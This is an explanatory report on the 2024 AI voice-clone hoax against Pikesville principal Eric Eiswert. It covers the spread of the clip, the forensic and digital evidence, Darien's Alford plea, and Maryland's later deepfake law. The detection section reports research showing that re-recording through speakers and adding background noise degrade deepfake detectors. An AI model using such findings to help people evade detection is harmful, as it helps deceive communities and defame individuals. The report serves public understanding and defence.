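# The AI voice-clone hoax against principal Eric Eiswert at Pikesville High School, 2024

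## What happened at Pikesville High School in January 2024?

In January 2024, a short audio recording spread across social media in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, a public school near Baltimore, Maryland, appeared to insult Black students, Black teachers and Jewish parents. Eiswert had said none of it. Police concluded that someone had made the clip with voice cloning, software that learns a person's voice from a sample and reads any typed text in that voice. In April 2024 they arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. A year later Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove the case but does not admit guilt. Until then, deepfakes (audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) had mostly drawn attention when they imitated politicians and celebrities, whereas Eiswert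 had no public profile outside his county.

### The school and the two men

Pikesville is about ten miles northwest of Baltimore and has 33,524 residents, according to Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*. On the day the clip spread, Russel and Price (2024) noted the area's sizable Black and Jewish communities in *Baltimore County Public Schools investigating alleged ‘highly offensive’ recording*. Kushner's *Welcome to Fakesville* (2024) describes a high school of around 900 students, most of them Black, in a mainly white town. In 2023, 80.6 percent of the school's white students were proficient in tenth-grade English, compared with 40 percent of its Black students, according to the Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet.

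Eiswert, who is white, had worked for Baltimore County Public Schools (BCPS) since 1997, first as a social studies teacher, and became principal at Pikesville in 2021. Darien, who is Black and went by DJ, joined BCPS in 2023 as a social studies teacher at another high school, according to The Baltimore Banner. He took over athletics at Pikesville that July.

Within months the two were in conflict. Most of what is public about the conflict comes from the charging documents, in which police set out their evidence for the arrest. These documents are accusations and rely heavily on what Eiswert told detectives. The main allegation concerns a payment of $1,916 (one newspaper gave $1,910) to Darien's roommate, who coached junior varsity basketball at the school. Police wrote that Darien bypassed the proper procedures and put the payment through the school payroll on the pretense that the roommate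 had also been assistant coach of the girls' soccer team. The soccer coach and players told school officials that the roommate had never helped during the season. Eiswert opened an inquiry in December 2023, and when he confronted Darien about the money, Darien called it "a mistake", according to Lake, in *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*.

Eiswert had already reprimanded Darien for dismissing a long-serving coach without approval, and had asked other administrators to watch him more closely. According to charging documents reported by The Baltimore Banner, a staff member friendly with Darien told Eiswert that Darien had promised to "take care of" paying her for a job, and Eiswert replied that there was no such job and no money for it. Eiswert had also warned Darien that the school might not keep him on the following semester, according to the arrest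 warrant, quoted in Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI*.

Police believed Darien made the recording because he was about to lose his job and wanted to discredit Eiswert, who was investigating him. Darien told detectives he had no part in making or releasing it. He eventually entered a plea to a charge of disturbing school operations, not theft, so the claim about the soccer payment remains an allegation.

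### How voice cloning works

Faking a speech used to require either a good impressionist or a large stock of recordings to cut up and rearrange. Cloning removes both requirements. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whom police consulted in this case, described the process to Finley (2024), in *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal’s voice*:

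1. The user uploads a sample of the target's speech to an online service. Thirty seconds will do, and the sample can come from a voicemail, a social media post or a secret recording.
2. Machine-learning software works out from the sample what the person sounds like.
3. The user types whatever the voice is to say.
4. The software generates audio of those words in the learned voice.

Cloned audio can consist entirely of words the target never spoke. The person making it needs no technical training and can type a new version if the first sounds wrong.

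The Baltimore Banner reported in March 2024, citing the Nieman Journalism Lab, that one minute of speech and a $5-a-month tool could be enough to clone a voice. Kushner paid $11 to try it on ElevenLabs, a leading commercial service, using samples of his own voice from the internet. Within minutes he could type any phrase and hear it in his own voice, though he called the results "middling" until he put in more effort.

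A three-minute video of Eiswert had been online since 2018, so a sample of his voice was easy to find. Prosecutors later told the court that Darien had instead used a recording of a private conversation in Eiswert's office.

Consent checks did little to prevent unauthorized voice cloning. Some vendors made users recite set sentences before cloning a voice, but many did not. Even in March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular products lacked basic safeguards against cloning a voice without permission.

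### What the recording contained

The clip lasts 42 seconds, according to a summary of a Washington Post report by NCJA, a criminal justice association. It sounds like one side of a conversation behind a closed door. The speaker complains about "ungrateful Black kids who can't test their way out of a paper bag" and about teachers who, in his view, fail to get them to grade level. He names staff members he says should never have been hired and promises to get rid of another person "one way or another". He adds that he will "join the other side" if he gets "one more complaint from one more Jew in this community". Atlanta Black Star's *‘He Did Not Say That’* includes a near-complete transcript.

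The clip mentioned "DJ", Darien's own nickname, so anyone who took it as real would have counted Darien among its victims. It also included the first name of the person the speaker seemed to be addressing. Many listeners took this to be the school's vice principal, who told police that no such conversation had ever happened, as Price (2024) reported from the charging documents.

### From three inboxes to the whole country

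At around 10 p.m. on Tuesday, January 16, three Pikesville staff members received an email at their school accounts from an unfamiliar Gmail address. The subject line was "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording" and an MP3 file was attached. Darien was one of the three recipients. Police later tied the Gmail account to him, which would mean he sent the recording to himself and two colleagues.

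One of those colleagues, a teacher disparaged in the clip, told police that she forwarded the email to a student who she knew would quickly spread it online and at school. She said she also sent it to news organizations and the NAACP. The other colleague told police that Darien and this teacher had called to tell her to check her email, according to The Baltimore Banner. Police did not charge either woman.

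Accounts differ on how soon the clip became public. Price, working from the charging documents, wrote that the email arrived about half an hour before the clip "went viral". According to the prosecution's statement of facts, the summary of evidence that a prosecutor read aloud at the 2025 plea hearing, the clip appeared on social media about 30 minutes after the email, as reported by Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) in *‘Life will never be the same’*. But Baltimore Jewish Times traced the first post to an Instagram account on Wednesday, January 17, and the Banner, describing the charging documents, reported that the email arrived the night before the clip went viral. These accounts are consistent if the clip appeared somewhere online at about 10:30 p.m. on Tuesday, half an hour after the email, then reached a mass audience and became a national story the next day.

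The Instagram account was @murder_ink_bmore, which posts about crime in Baltimore and then had about 240,000 followers. Its operator named Eiswert as the speaker and alleged in the caption that he had faced similar accusations at Catonsville High School, where he used to work. The president of the county teachers' union told Kushner that she played the post in her office that Wednesday morning. During the day BCPS opened an investigation, and its superintendent called the statements "deeply disturbing" but said the school system could not yet confirm that the recording was genuine. At 5 p.m. a civil rights activist with more than 900,000 followers shared the clip on X, wrote that he was "in no way surprised", and demanded that BCPS fire Eiswert. His post was more persuasive because Eiswert had taught him. (Kushner says this was at Pikesville; the Banner, which interviewed several people from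 Catonsville, says it was at Catonsville.) By then the clip was also on TikTok. At 8 p.m. a detective came to Eiswert's door with officers who were there to guard the house against people threatening him. Eiswert said that he had never had the conversation.

The Instagram post drew more than 27,000 shares and 2,800 comments, according to a New York Times report that the blogger apicciano reproduced in *Athletic director used AI software to create a racist and antisemitic audio*. Within hours, one of the most shared versions was on its way past two million views, some 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. Views include repeat plays, so the number of people who heard that version that day could be well below two million. Other copies were also circulating.

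### Why people believed it

Alfie Malone, a part-time postman and podcaster who lives in Baltimore, did more checking than most people before sharing the clip. After seeing people he knew post it, he found genuine recordings of Eiswert on social media and compared them. He told the BBC that they sounded the same, so he shared it.

It was a sensible thing to try, but cloning is designed to defeat that test. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes in only about 11 percent of trials, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything. Barrington and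 colleagues made the clones with ElevenLabs' instant service, using just two recordings of each speaker.

A second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They identified the clones about 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The voices belonged to strangers, and most clips lasted only a few seconds. Listeners did somewhat better on longer clips, so people in Pikesville who knew Eiswert and heard all 42 seconds may have had a better chance of detecting the fake. But unlike the second group, they had no warning that a fake was possible.

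The audio format also made the fake harder to spot. Listeners had no face to check for odd movements, and the accounts that turned the clip into a video added only still images. Listeners would also expect a secretly recorded rant to sound rough. The BBC's reporter listened carefully and noticed a monotonous delivery and clear edits between sentences, but few people scrolling on a phone would have been listening for those.

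The speaker also used school jargon such as "grade-level expectations" and the names of real employees, which an outsider was unlikely to know. Listeners reasonably took this as a sign that the clip came from inside the school, and if the prosecution's evidence is right, it did. Such details can help identify who made a recording, but they are not evidence that it is genuine.

Malone gave most weight to how true the clip felt. It reminded him of slurs and discrimination he had faced at school and at work. He told the BBC that "in the back of your mind" a Black person already suspects that others think this way, and the recording seemed to confirm it. Others in the community had more specific reasons. A Pikesville senior told the Banner that she had seen Black students treated differently from white ones, and that she had once asked Eiswert what he was doing about the gap in test scores but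 got no useful answer. A former Catonsville student remembered white classmates getting lighter punishments than a Black friend for similar misconduct. The president of the county's NAACP chapter said she was "disappointed but not surprised", but she also wanted to know whether Eiswert had really said it.

People who doubted the clip, like those who believed it, found little evidence in the audio itself and relied mostly on what they already thought of Eiswert. Two of his former colleagues at Catonsville told the Banner that they had never heard him talk like that, and one recalled him backing a diversity program that other teachers resisted.

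### The union's doubts

The exception was Billy Burke, head of the Council of Administrative and Supervisory Employees, the union for BCPS principals and other school administrators. Burke said almost at once that the union believed the clip was AI-generated. He told The Baltimore Banner that no other voice can be heard in what is supposed to be a conversation, and he told the Baltimore Jewish Times that there was no background noise. In a later statement to CNN, he said that schools are "busy, loud places" and that none of that noise was audible. He added that the words seemed scripted, as if someone had chosen them to defame the speaker, protect the people he named and insult the community.

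These were good questions, but they fell well short of proof. A quiet office with the door shut would explain the silence, and a listener who let the principal vent would explain the missing voice. The point about scripting is the strongest of the three because it raises the question of who stood to gain, but Burke made that point to CNN in April, after police had announced an arrest. He had also met Eiswert and found him believable, but that did little to persuade people who hadn't met him.

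When the Banner published the union's explanation in January, readers grew angrier because they saw the talk of AI as an attempt to dodge responsibility, the BBC reported. They had some reason to be suspicious, since Burke's job was to defend Eiswert, he had no forensic analysis to show, and a guilty person would now blame AI too. In the Banner's first article, Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said that a few sentences from a YouTube clip would be enough to fake a voice, but that he had also seen chief executives and public officials blame AI for things that others claimed they had said.

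On January 23, Burke also addressed the county school board and asked people not to rush to judgment. He spoke by phone because he had been getting harassing emails and did not feel safe coming in person.

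## How did investigators establish that the recording was fake, and who made it?

Police had to work out whether the clip was a real recording of Eiswert, whether AI had produced the voice, and who had made it. These questions need different evidence, because a person can fake a recording without AI by cutting up and rearranging real speech, and proof that a recording is fake does not identify who made it. Forensic specialists use the term "authentication" for deciding whether a recording is what it appears to be, and "attribution" for establishing who made it. In this case, investigators relied mainly on audio analysis for authentication, and on subpoenas and a locked phone for attribution.

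### Detectors and human ears

The first technical results to become public appeared in The Baltimore Banner in March 2024, seven weeks before the arrest. The newspaper reported that Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics lab at the University at Buffalo, had run the clip through five detectors, three built by his lab. Four rated it AI-generated with 99 percent certainty and one with 74 percent. The lower score came from a tool that looks for traces of a vocoder, the component that turns a synthesized voice into audio, and Lyu considered that tool less reliable. Reality Defender, a company that sells detection software, also judged the clip almost certainly AI-generated. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, thought someone had played the clip through a speaker and recorded it on another device, probably to hide where it came from.

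The agreement of all five detectors falls short of proof, because detectors of that period did badly on audio from the internet. The 99 percent is the software's own confidence score, which does not mean that it errs on one clip in a hundred. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They tested three open-source detectors on it and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip; guessing gives 0.5. The three detectors had scored 0.99 or 1.00 on older test sets but scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on the new audio. The best of eight commercial detectors reached 0.93 and classified 89 percent of clips correctly. That figure may be too high, because the researchers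 had used commercial detectors to help label some of the doubtful clips. The Banner did not name Lyu's five detectors, so they may have been better than the three open-source ones.

According to the police and the prosecution's expert, someone had added background noise to the Pikesville clip. Such noise made detectors less accurate in tests by Chandra and colleagues. Retraining the open-source detectors on part of the new audio helped a lot, but accuracy was still about 8 percent lower on clips with background noise and 18 percent lower on clips with music.

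Newer tests of audio deepfake detectors give very mixed results. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested eleven academic detectors on 24,529 short speech clips, real and fake, from seven social media and video platforms in 14 languages. They compared equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly flags real clips as often as it misses fakes. Nine of the eleven had rates below 8 percent on a standard laboratory test, but all eleven had rates between 40 and 50 percent on the social media clips, where 50 percent is equivalent to guessing. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that commercial detectors far outperform open-source ones trained on a 2019 academic dataset in two public rankings. One of those rankings tests detectors on modern cloned voices, using labels the vendors cannot see. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection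 Benchmark* (2026) reports that its top score in October was 99.93 percent, or three mistakes in 4,524 files.

The best commercial software now catches nearly all clones on at least one test, but academic detectors still fail on audio that has passed through social media. Re-recording also makes fakes harder to detect. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites a test called EchoFake, in which researchers played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Detectors not trained on that material had equal error rates of 38 to 56 percent. If Colman was right about the loudspeaker, the Pikesville clip had been both re-recorded and passed through social media.

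People are worse than good software at detecting cloned voices. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, the 300 participants spotted 61 percent of clones but also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI, and a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger test, run as an online game. Each of 1,768 players heard one clip at a time, real or fake with equal probability, and learned the answer after each guess. The fakes came from 138 systems, and players heard the harder ones more often. Over 35,532 judgments, players caught 71.2 percent of fakes, compared with 72.9 percent in a similar 2021 study. They caught 61.3 percent of fakes from commercial services, which an amateur would probably use, close to Barrington's figure. The detector that ran alongside them was right 94.5 percent of the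 time.

Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent between the two studies. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of all audio. That may be right, but a change in the clips could also explain some of the drop, because two of the three collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 came out after the 2021 study.

Listeners' confidence is also a poor guide to whether a voice is real. Some of Eiswert's former students declared on social media that the voice on the recording was definitely his. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge 20 real and 20 cloned voices and rate their confidence in each judgment. The participants did better than chance, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

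Lyu told the Banner that the tools he had used were not as good as DNA or fingerprints, that a court might not accept them, and that prosecutors would need other evidence.

### What Grigoras found in the signal

Police consulted two academics who could examine the audio by hand, Hany Farid and Catalin Grigoras. Grigoras is an electrical engineer who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver and has worked in the field for 30 years. An FBI agent was the first to contact him, and he worked on the case for free.

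Grigoras explained his analysis on January 27, 2025, at a Daubert hearing, where a judge decides before trial whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Nearly everything public about his testimony comes from Berman, a Maryland lawyer who worked from the court's audio record without an official transcript. The Baltimore Banner confirms a motions hearing that day and that FBI agents arrested Darien on separate federal charges when he arrived, but it does not cover the testimony. Darien let his lawyer continue the hearing without him.

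Grigoras made a working copy of the audio and examined its waveform, its power and other statistics, then the speech and the background noise. He told the court that he had followed published standards that specialists in the field accept. He was looking for anything that an ordinary recording could not explain, and according to Berman he found several such things:

- The signal had six major discontinuities, meaning sudden breaks that suggest editing or synthesis.
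- The background noise was different before and after a break. In a continuous recording of one room, the hum and hiss carry on through the pauses.
- One word was cut short.
- The voice spoke for 44 seconds without a breath, when an adult takes one every three to five seconds.

His report also mentions "consecutive zero levels", stretches where the signal drops to exactly zero. A microphone in a real office nearly always picks up something, so total silence usually means that software made or processed the gap.

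Grigoras's figure of 44 seconds differs from the clip's length in reports by the Washington Post (42 seconds) and Fox News (41). He worked from copies posted online, and one of those could easily have had a couple of extra seconds at one end, or he may have been giving the length of the whole file. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because a person ranting for 41 seconds would also need to breathe.

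From all this, Grigoras concluded that the audio was inconsistent with an original recording, even one that someone had uploaded to X. Without the finding about X, the defense could have blamed the oddities on uploading, because social media sites compress audio and throw away detail.

### Why he could not say it was AI

Grigoras would not testify that AI had produced the voice. In his report he wrote that the signal contained "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". He left open whether someone had generated the speech with AI and then edited it, or had built it by hand from real recordings.

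None of Grigoras's findings shows whether the recording was spliced together from real speech or generated with AI. Splicing real speech leaves breaks, clipped words and jumps in background noise, but so does joining several pieces of AI output, and he noted that AI tools can produce similar breaks and silences by themselves. Either method could also explain the missing breaths. The six breaks divide the 44-second recording into seven pieces of about six seconds each, short enough to say on one breath, and an editor could have trimmed the breaths in between. Grigoras also believed that someone had added background noise afterwards, covering fine details that might have identified the method.

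He did think manual editing was less likely, because he said it would be hard to build a whole speech like this one that way, and it would take a vast amount of source material and a lot of time. He was judging by the effort required, though, and had found no trace of AI in the signal.

The defense argued that the State did not know whether AI or a human editor had made the clip. The judge said this was an issue for the jury and did not really matter, and admitted the report. The ruling only allowed a jury to hear the evidence, and none did because Darien entered his plea three months later.

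Police and prosecutors described Grigoras's findings differently than he did. In the charging documents, as quoted by The Baltimore Banner, detectives wrote that he had found "traces of AI-generated content with human editing after the fact". The prosecutor's statement of facts in April 2025 also credited him with finding traces of AI, according to Segelbaum and Griffin, although he had already told the court that he could not say AI was the source.

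It is unclear how this happened. Grigoras may have given police a stronger opinion in early 2024 than he later put in a report. Detectives may have paraphrased "this resembles what AI tools produce" as "this contains traces of AI", and the prosecutor may have copied them. Berman's quotation from the report also ends in an ellipsis, so a qualification could follow. Still, an expert's own report and testimony should count for more than a detective's paraphrase, even when the expert's words reach the public through one lawyer's article.

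Farid's finding also fits either method. Police wrote that he thought someone had manipulated the recording and that "multiple recordings were spliced together using unknown software", Lake reported. Splicing shows that the clip is not one continuous recording of a man talking, but the pieces could have been real or cloned speech.

At the news conference after the arrest, police chief Robert McCullough said police had "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic" and that AI had generated it. Farid was more cautious, telling NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that the analysts had found the recording suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. McCullough turned out to have good reason for his claim about authenticity, but in April 2024 the audio analysis did not justify his claim that AI had generated the recording.

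Police also never gave Grigoras the original file. He recommended that they get it, but they gave him one or two links to a website where someone had posted the clip. This is strange because the sender had emailed an MP3 to three school accounts, and a copy from one of those inboxes would have been closer to the source than anything on social media. It might have preserved details that compression destroyed, including signs of AI. Berman found no defense challenge to the chain of custody, the record of where evidence has been and who has handled it.

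### The email account

Eiswert had named Darien as a suspect on the first day, telling detectives that Darien was good with technology and seemed to know about AI. This was only a lead, because Eiswert had a strong reason to want someone else blamed.

The email came from a Gmail account called TJFOUST9. Price reported from the charging documents that detectives subpoenaed Google, AT&T and T-Mobile over two months. Google's records gave them the IP address used to create the account. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which the provider can usually match to a customer. Here the customer was Darien's grandmother. WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI* reports that the account was first opened at her home in Los Angeles.

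Google also had a recovery phone number for the account, which lets a user who is locked out get back in. Police traced the number to Darien.

Together, the IP address and the phone number make a strong case that Darien controlled the account, though neither would be enough alone. Anyone using his grandmother's internet connection could have opened the account, and someone trying to frame him could have entered his phone number. But that person would also have needed access to his grandmother's connection, on the other side of the country from Pikesville. Darien told detectives that he did not recognize the account.

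The email records could not show who had made the audio, because a person can send out a fake that someone else created and can even believe it is real.

### The school network logs

Police first looked for evidence of Darien's AI use on the school system's network. A BCPS technology employee searched his activity and found that he had used OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on December 18, December 19 and January 15, the day before the email. Police linked the searches for OpenAI tools to paid OpenAI accounts, according to CBS News' *School principal was framed using AI-generated racist rant, police say*.

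Darien's use of ChatGPT and Bing Chat got a lot of attention at the time of the arrest, but it was weak evidence. Both chatbots mainly wrote text, and neither let the public clone a voice from a recording. Detectives seem to have understood this, because the court documents quoted by the NZ Herald make the looser claim that such tools can "tell users what steps to take to create synthetic media". Darien could have asked a chatbot how to clone a voice, or had it write the script. But millions of people were by then using these tools for routine tasks, such as drafting an email to parents or a basketball schedule. Published accounts of the logs include dates and the names of services, but not what he typed.

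The timing of the December visits is suggestive, because Eiswert opened his inquiry into the soccer payment that month. But when police arrested Darien, they had good evidence that the recording was fake and that he had sent it, and could only guess how he might have made it.

### The phone

Police had a warrant for Darien's phone but could not unlock it for nine months. Lawyers were still arguing over its contents at the January 2025 hearing, where the defense objected that prosecutors had named a police sergeant as an expert too late. Prosecutors replied that they had found new evidence in a download from a phone. The judge left the dispute for later.

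In April 2025, the prosecutor read a statement of facts describing what detectives had found. According to Segelbaum and Griffin's report of the statement, Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", created an account on a website, bought a subscription and uploaded audio of a private conversation he had with Eiswert in Eiswert's office in 2023. He had also uploaded audio files to his Gmail account, including one called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3".

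WMAR reported that Darien paid for the cloning service through PayPal and that the purchase was connected to his Apple iCloud account. It also reported that browsing history tied his use of the service to his home IP address, and that the phone held two recordings from the 2023 conversation, portions of which he had uploaded.

This is much better evidence than the network logs, because it shows that Eiswert's voice was put into a voice-cloning tool on an account that Darien paid for. It is also strong evidence on the question Grigoras could not settle, whether the recording was cloned or edited by hand. Editing by hand would have taken far more material than two recordings of one conversation, whereas cloning needs only a short sample.

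Neither news report mentions a record from the service of the typed script or of a generated file that matched the clip. Such a record would have removed almost all doubt, and prosecutors may have had one. The defense never cross-examined anyone about the phone evidence at a trial, so the public has only the prosecution's summary of it.

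## What was Darien convicted of, and how has the law changed since?

Darien's only conviction over the recording is for disturbing school operations, a misdemeanor with a maximum of six months in jail, and he received a four-month sentence. When the clip came out, Maryland had no law specifically against faking someone's voice to hurt them. One took effect in October 2026, too late to apply to him.

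### The arrest and the charges

On the morning of April 25, 2024, Darien was boarding a flight to Houston at Baltimore's BWI Marshall Airport. Officers had flagged his checked bag because of how he had packed a gun in it, then found a warrant for his arrest, as Price (2024) reported in *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal*. McCullough, the county police chief, said his officers had planned to serve the warrant that day anyway. He did not know whether Darien was fleeing or just had travel plans. Darien left jail on a $5,000 bond.

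Police charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school activities. The theft charge was about the soccer payment. Stalking usually means a pattern of behavior, so that charge is hard to apply to a single recording, and the retaliation charge would have required proof of motive. The school charge was much easier to prove, because the clip had clearly disrupted the school. But it carried at most six months in jail and a $2,500 fine, according to The Banner, and the penalty is the same whether or not the disturbance also ruins someone's reputation.

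Scott Shellenberger, the state's attorney (chief prosecutor) for the county, said his office had never prosecuted a case involving AI before. He later said he went through the law books thinking, "Oh my goodness, there's nothing there", until his staff found the school charge. He told The Banner that if the victim had not been a principal, prosecutors would have had no clear way to charge anyone for the fake.

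Maryland's identity fraud statute was mainly aimed at people seeking money. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), it covered taking on someone's identity to get something of value, to get health care or health information, to avoid a debt, or to escape prosecution. Police thought Darien wanted to discredit Eiswert, a purpose the statute didn't list.

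Shellenberger said at the time of the arrest that he would probably ask the legislature for a new law. Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor at George Washington University, told The Banner that existing law was adequate, and that someone who spliced words together with a tape recorder would have raised the same issues. He was right about the tape recorder, but the comparison supports Shellenberger's case because it shows that the law had a gap covering malicious impersonation by any method. A spliced tape of Eiswert would have been subject to the same six-month limit, and a spliced tape of a shopkeeper might not have supported any charge.

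### The plea and the sentence

The FBI arrested Darien in January 2025, the day before his state trial was due to start, which delayed the trial. The state case ended on April 28, 2025, in Baltimore County Circuit Court. Lockman and Valera report in *Baltimore man takes plea deal after allegedly framing a former principal* that Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations and prosecutors dropped the other three charges. Prosecutors asked for a six-month sentence, the maximum.

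Some reports treated Darien's Alford plea as an ordinary guilty plea. Lockman and Valera explained the plea correctly but wrote in the next sentence that Darien "pled guilty". An Alford plea leads to a conviction and a sentence, as a guilty plea does, but Darien did not admit that he made the recording. The court convicted him of disturbing a school, not of making a deepfake.

His lawyer, Jasmine Hope, asked the judge to consider that he had no criminal record and that the offense was nonviolent. Segelbaum and Griffin reported that she called it a "new type of situation" and said Darien could not have anticipated charges or other consequences. Her claim is believable about the charges, since prosecutors themselves had trouble finding one, but much less so about the other consequences of releasing a recording like this.

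Hope also said that people at the school constantly reprimanded and yelled at Darien, which left him feeling belittled and powerless. She said he had continued his education despite a traumatic childhood, earning a bachelor's and a master's degree. The Banner had found that he never graduated from the university listed on his resume.

Darien apologized and said he was taking responsibility "for my part", but that he had never meant to harm anyone and had done "what I thought was right based on the knowledge that I had". Someone who had passed on a recording he thought was real could have said almost the same. Darien also said that it is never right to take out his anger and frustration on others, which sounds closer to an admission. Deputy State's Attorney John Cox said afterwards that Darien was "still not accepting full responsibility".

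Judge Jan Marshall Alexander sentenced Darien to four months and said he was showing him grace because of the apology. He also said Darien had harmed the principal, the school, and the legacy of people who have actually experienced racism. "It is real. It happens. We live it," said Alexander, who is Black, adding that people cannot bring it up whenever they feel like it. He said Eiswert clearly had not made the recording, but that a good part of the community would always see Eiswert differently.

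In the federal case, Darien pleaded guilty in August 2026 to one count of sexual exploitation of a child, The Banner reported. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison on November 10, 2026, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). The federal sentence does not include any time for the recording.

### What Senate Bill 8 prohibits

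Shellenberger got his new law on the second attempt. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator, introduced a version in 2025 as Senate Bill 905. It was scheduled for a committee hearing on February 26, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2025), but never passed. Hester told The Banner that the bill failed because legislators have only 90 days a year to get through a great many bills.

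She tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 8 and cited Pikesville in her testimony. The Senate passed it 45–0 on March 19 and the House passed it 132–0 on April 10, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2026). Governor Wes Moore signed it on May 12 as Chapter 445 of the year's laws, and it took effect on October 1.

The enacted text, the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), adds these offenses to the identity fraud statute:

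- **Misusing identifying information.** Using someone's personal identifying information without consent in order to cause harm is a misdemeanor, with up to one year in jail and a $500 fine. The statute already counted a person's name, workplace and voice print as identifying information.
- **Assuming an identity to hurt someone.** Taking on another person's identity to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce them carries the same penalty.
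- **Harmful deepfakes.** Using AI or a "deepfake representation" to cause harm by impersonating or falsely depicting someone is a felony. So is using either one to create or distribute false records in order to harm someone, obtain their identifying information or gain something of value. The maximum is five years and $10,000 if there is one victim, and ten years and $15,000 if there are more.

All of them require the person to act knowingly, willfully and with fraudulent intent. "Harm" means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damages. Victims of the felony can also sue whoever committed it, without waiting for a conviction, and a judge can order that person to stop.

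### How it would apply to the Pikesville recording

Suppose someone today uploaded a principal's voice to a cloning website and emailed the result to colleagues from an anonymous account, as prosecutors said Darien did.

The first element is the use of AI or a deepfake representation. The definition of a deepfake representation includes an audio recording made by "electronic, mechanical, or other means", so prosecutors would not have to prove whether AI or a human editor had produced the speech, a question Grigoras left open.

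Unfortunately, the Act's wording is poorly suited to audio. A deepfake representation has to be "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable human being", and the Act defines that phrase only for "an image". A defense lawyer could therefore argue that a voice recording can never meet the test. Prosecutors could rely on the words "artificial intelligence" instead, but the Act takes its definition of that term from state procurement law, which describes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" and doesn't mention generating content. The state attorney general's consumer protection division pointed out this omission in January 2026 and suggested a better definition, but legislators kept the old one.

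A judge would probably reject both arguments, because the Act lists audio recordings and its sponsor had a faked voice in mind. But courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, so a good lawyer would still raise both arguments.

The Act does not define fraudulent intent. If it means trying to pass off a fake as real, the evidence would be strong, because the sender used an unfamiliar address and a subject line that presented the clip as the principal's own words. Darien denied any intent to harm, but a jury could infer it from the script, which seems designed to make people despise the speaker.

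The wording on harm is less clear. Under the original bill, impersonating someone with intent to mislead was enough. The final text prohibits using AI "to cause harm", which could mean either that the person intended harm or that harm resulted. At Pikesville the difference may not have mattered, because Eiswert received threats and needed police at his house, so serious emotional distress would be easy to argue. Economic damages would be harder to argue, since BCPS kept him employed.

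Prosecutors might also find more than one victim. The Act applies when someone harms one person by impersonating another, so the employees insulted in the clip could count as victims if they suffered serious distress. Multiple victims would raise the maximum sentence to ten years, 20 times the maximum for the school charge. People like Malone, who shared the clip because they believed it, would not be liable, since they had no fraudulent intent.

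The right to sue would have helped Eiswert little in the first few days, because police had not yet traced the email account. The Act also lets victims sue only those who committed the offense. It gives them no obvious way to force a social media company, or someone who shared the clip in good faith, to take it down.

None of this could apply to Darien. The US Constitution forbids states from punishing people under criminal laws passed after they acted, and the recording spread more than two and a half years before Senate Bill 8 took effect. Eiswert's own lawsuits are based on other law.

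### Objections to the bill

Despite the unanimous votes, the bill had opponents. The Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Position on Proposed Legislation* (2026) called the identical House bill so vague and overbroad that the state would use it to "criminalize and suppress free speech". The office agreed that harmful deepfakes were a real problem.

Plante's *Testimony for SB0008* (2026), a letter of support from a coalition of activists, opens the legislature's file of Senate testimony. In the same file, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, objected that the word "mislead" could cover parody and satire. It also worried that public figures would ask judges to block a film before its release, censorship that American courts strongly disfavor. The association wanted "mislead" removed and an exemption added for parody, news and commentary.

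The Maryland State's Attorneys' Association, which represents prosecutors, replied that the bill was too narrow to cover satire because it required proof of fraudulent intent, lack of consent and intent to cause harm. This was slightly overstated, because the felony provision contains nothing about consent.

The legislature had legal advice on an earlier, different draft. In the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Proposed Language for Bill Concerning Deepfakes* (2024), Assistant Attorney General Natalie Bilbrough wrote that a ban on all deepfakes would probably be unconstitutional, but that a ban on fraudulent ones would probably survive because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. She added that the law would be safer the more closely the offense resembled forgery. She warned against covering trivial harms, such as a deepfake of a parent that tricks a child into eating spinach,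 and recommended considering exemptions for news, satire and comedy.

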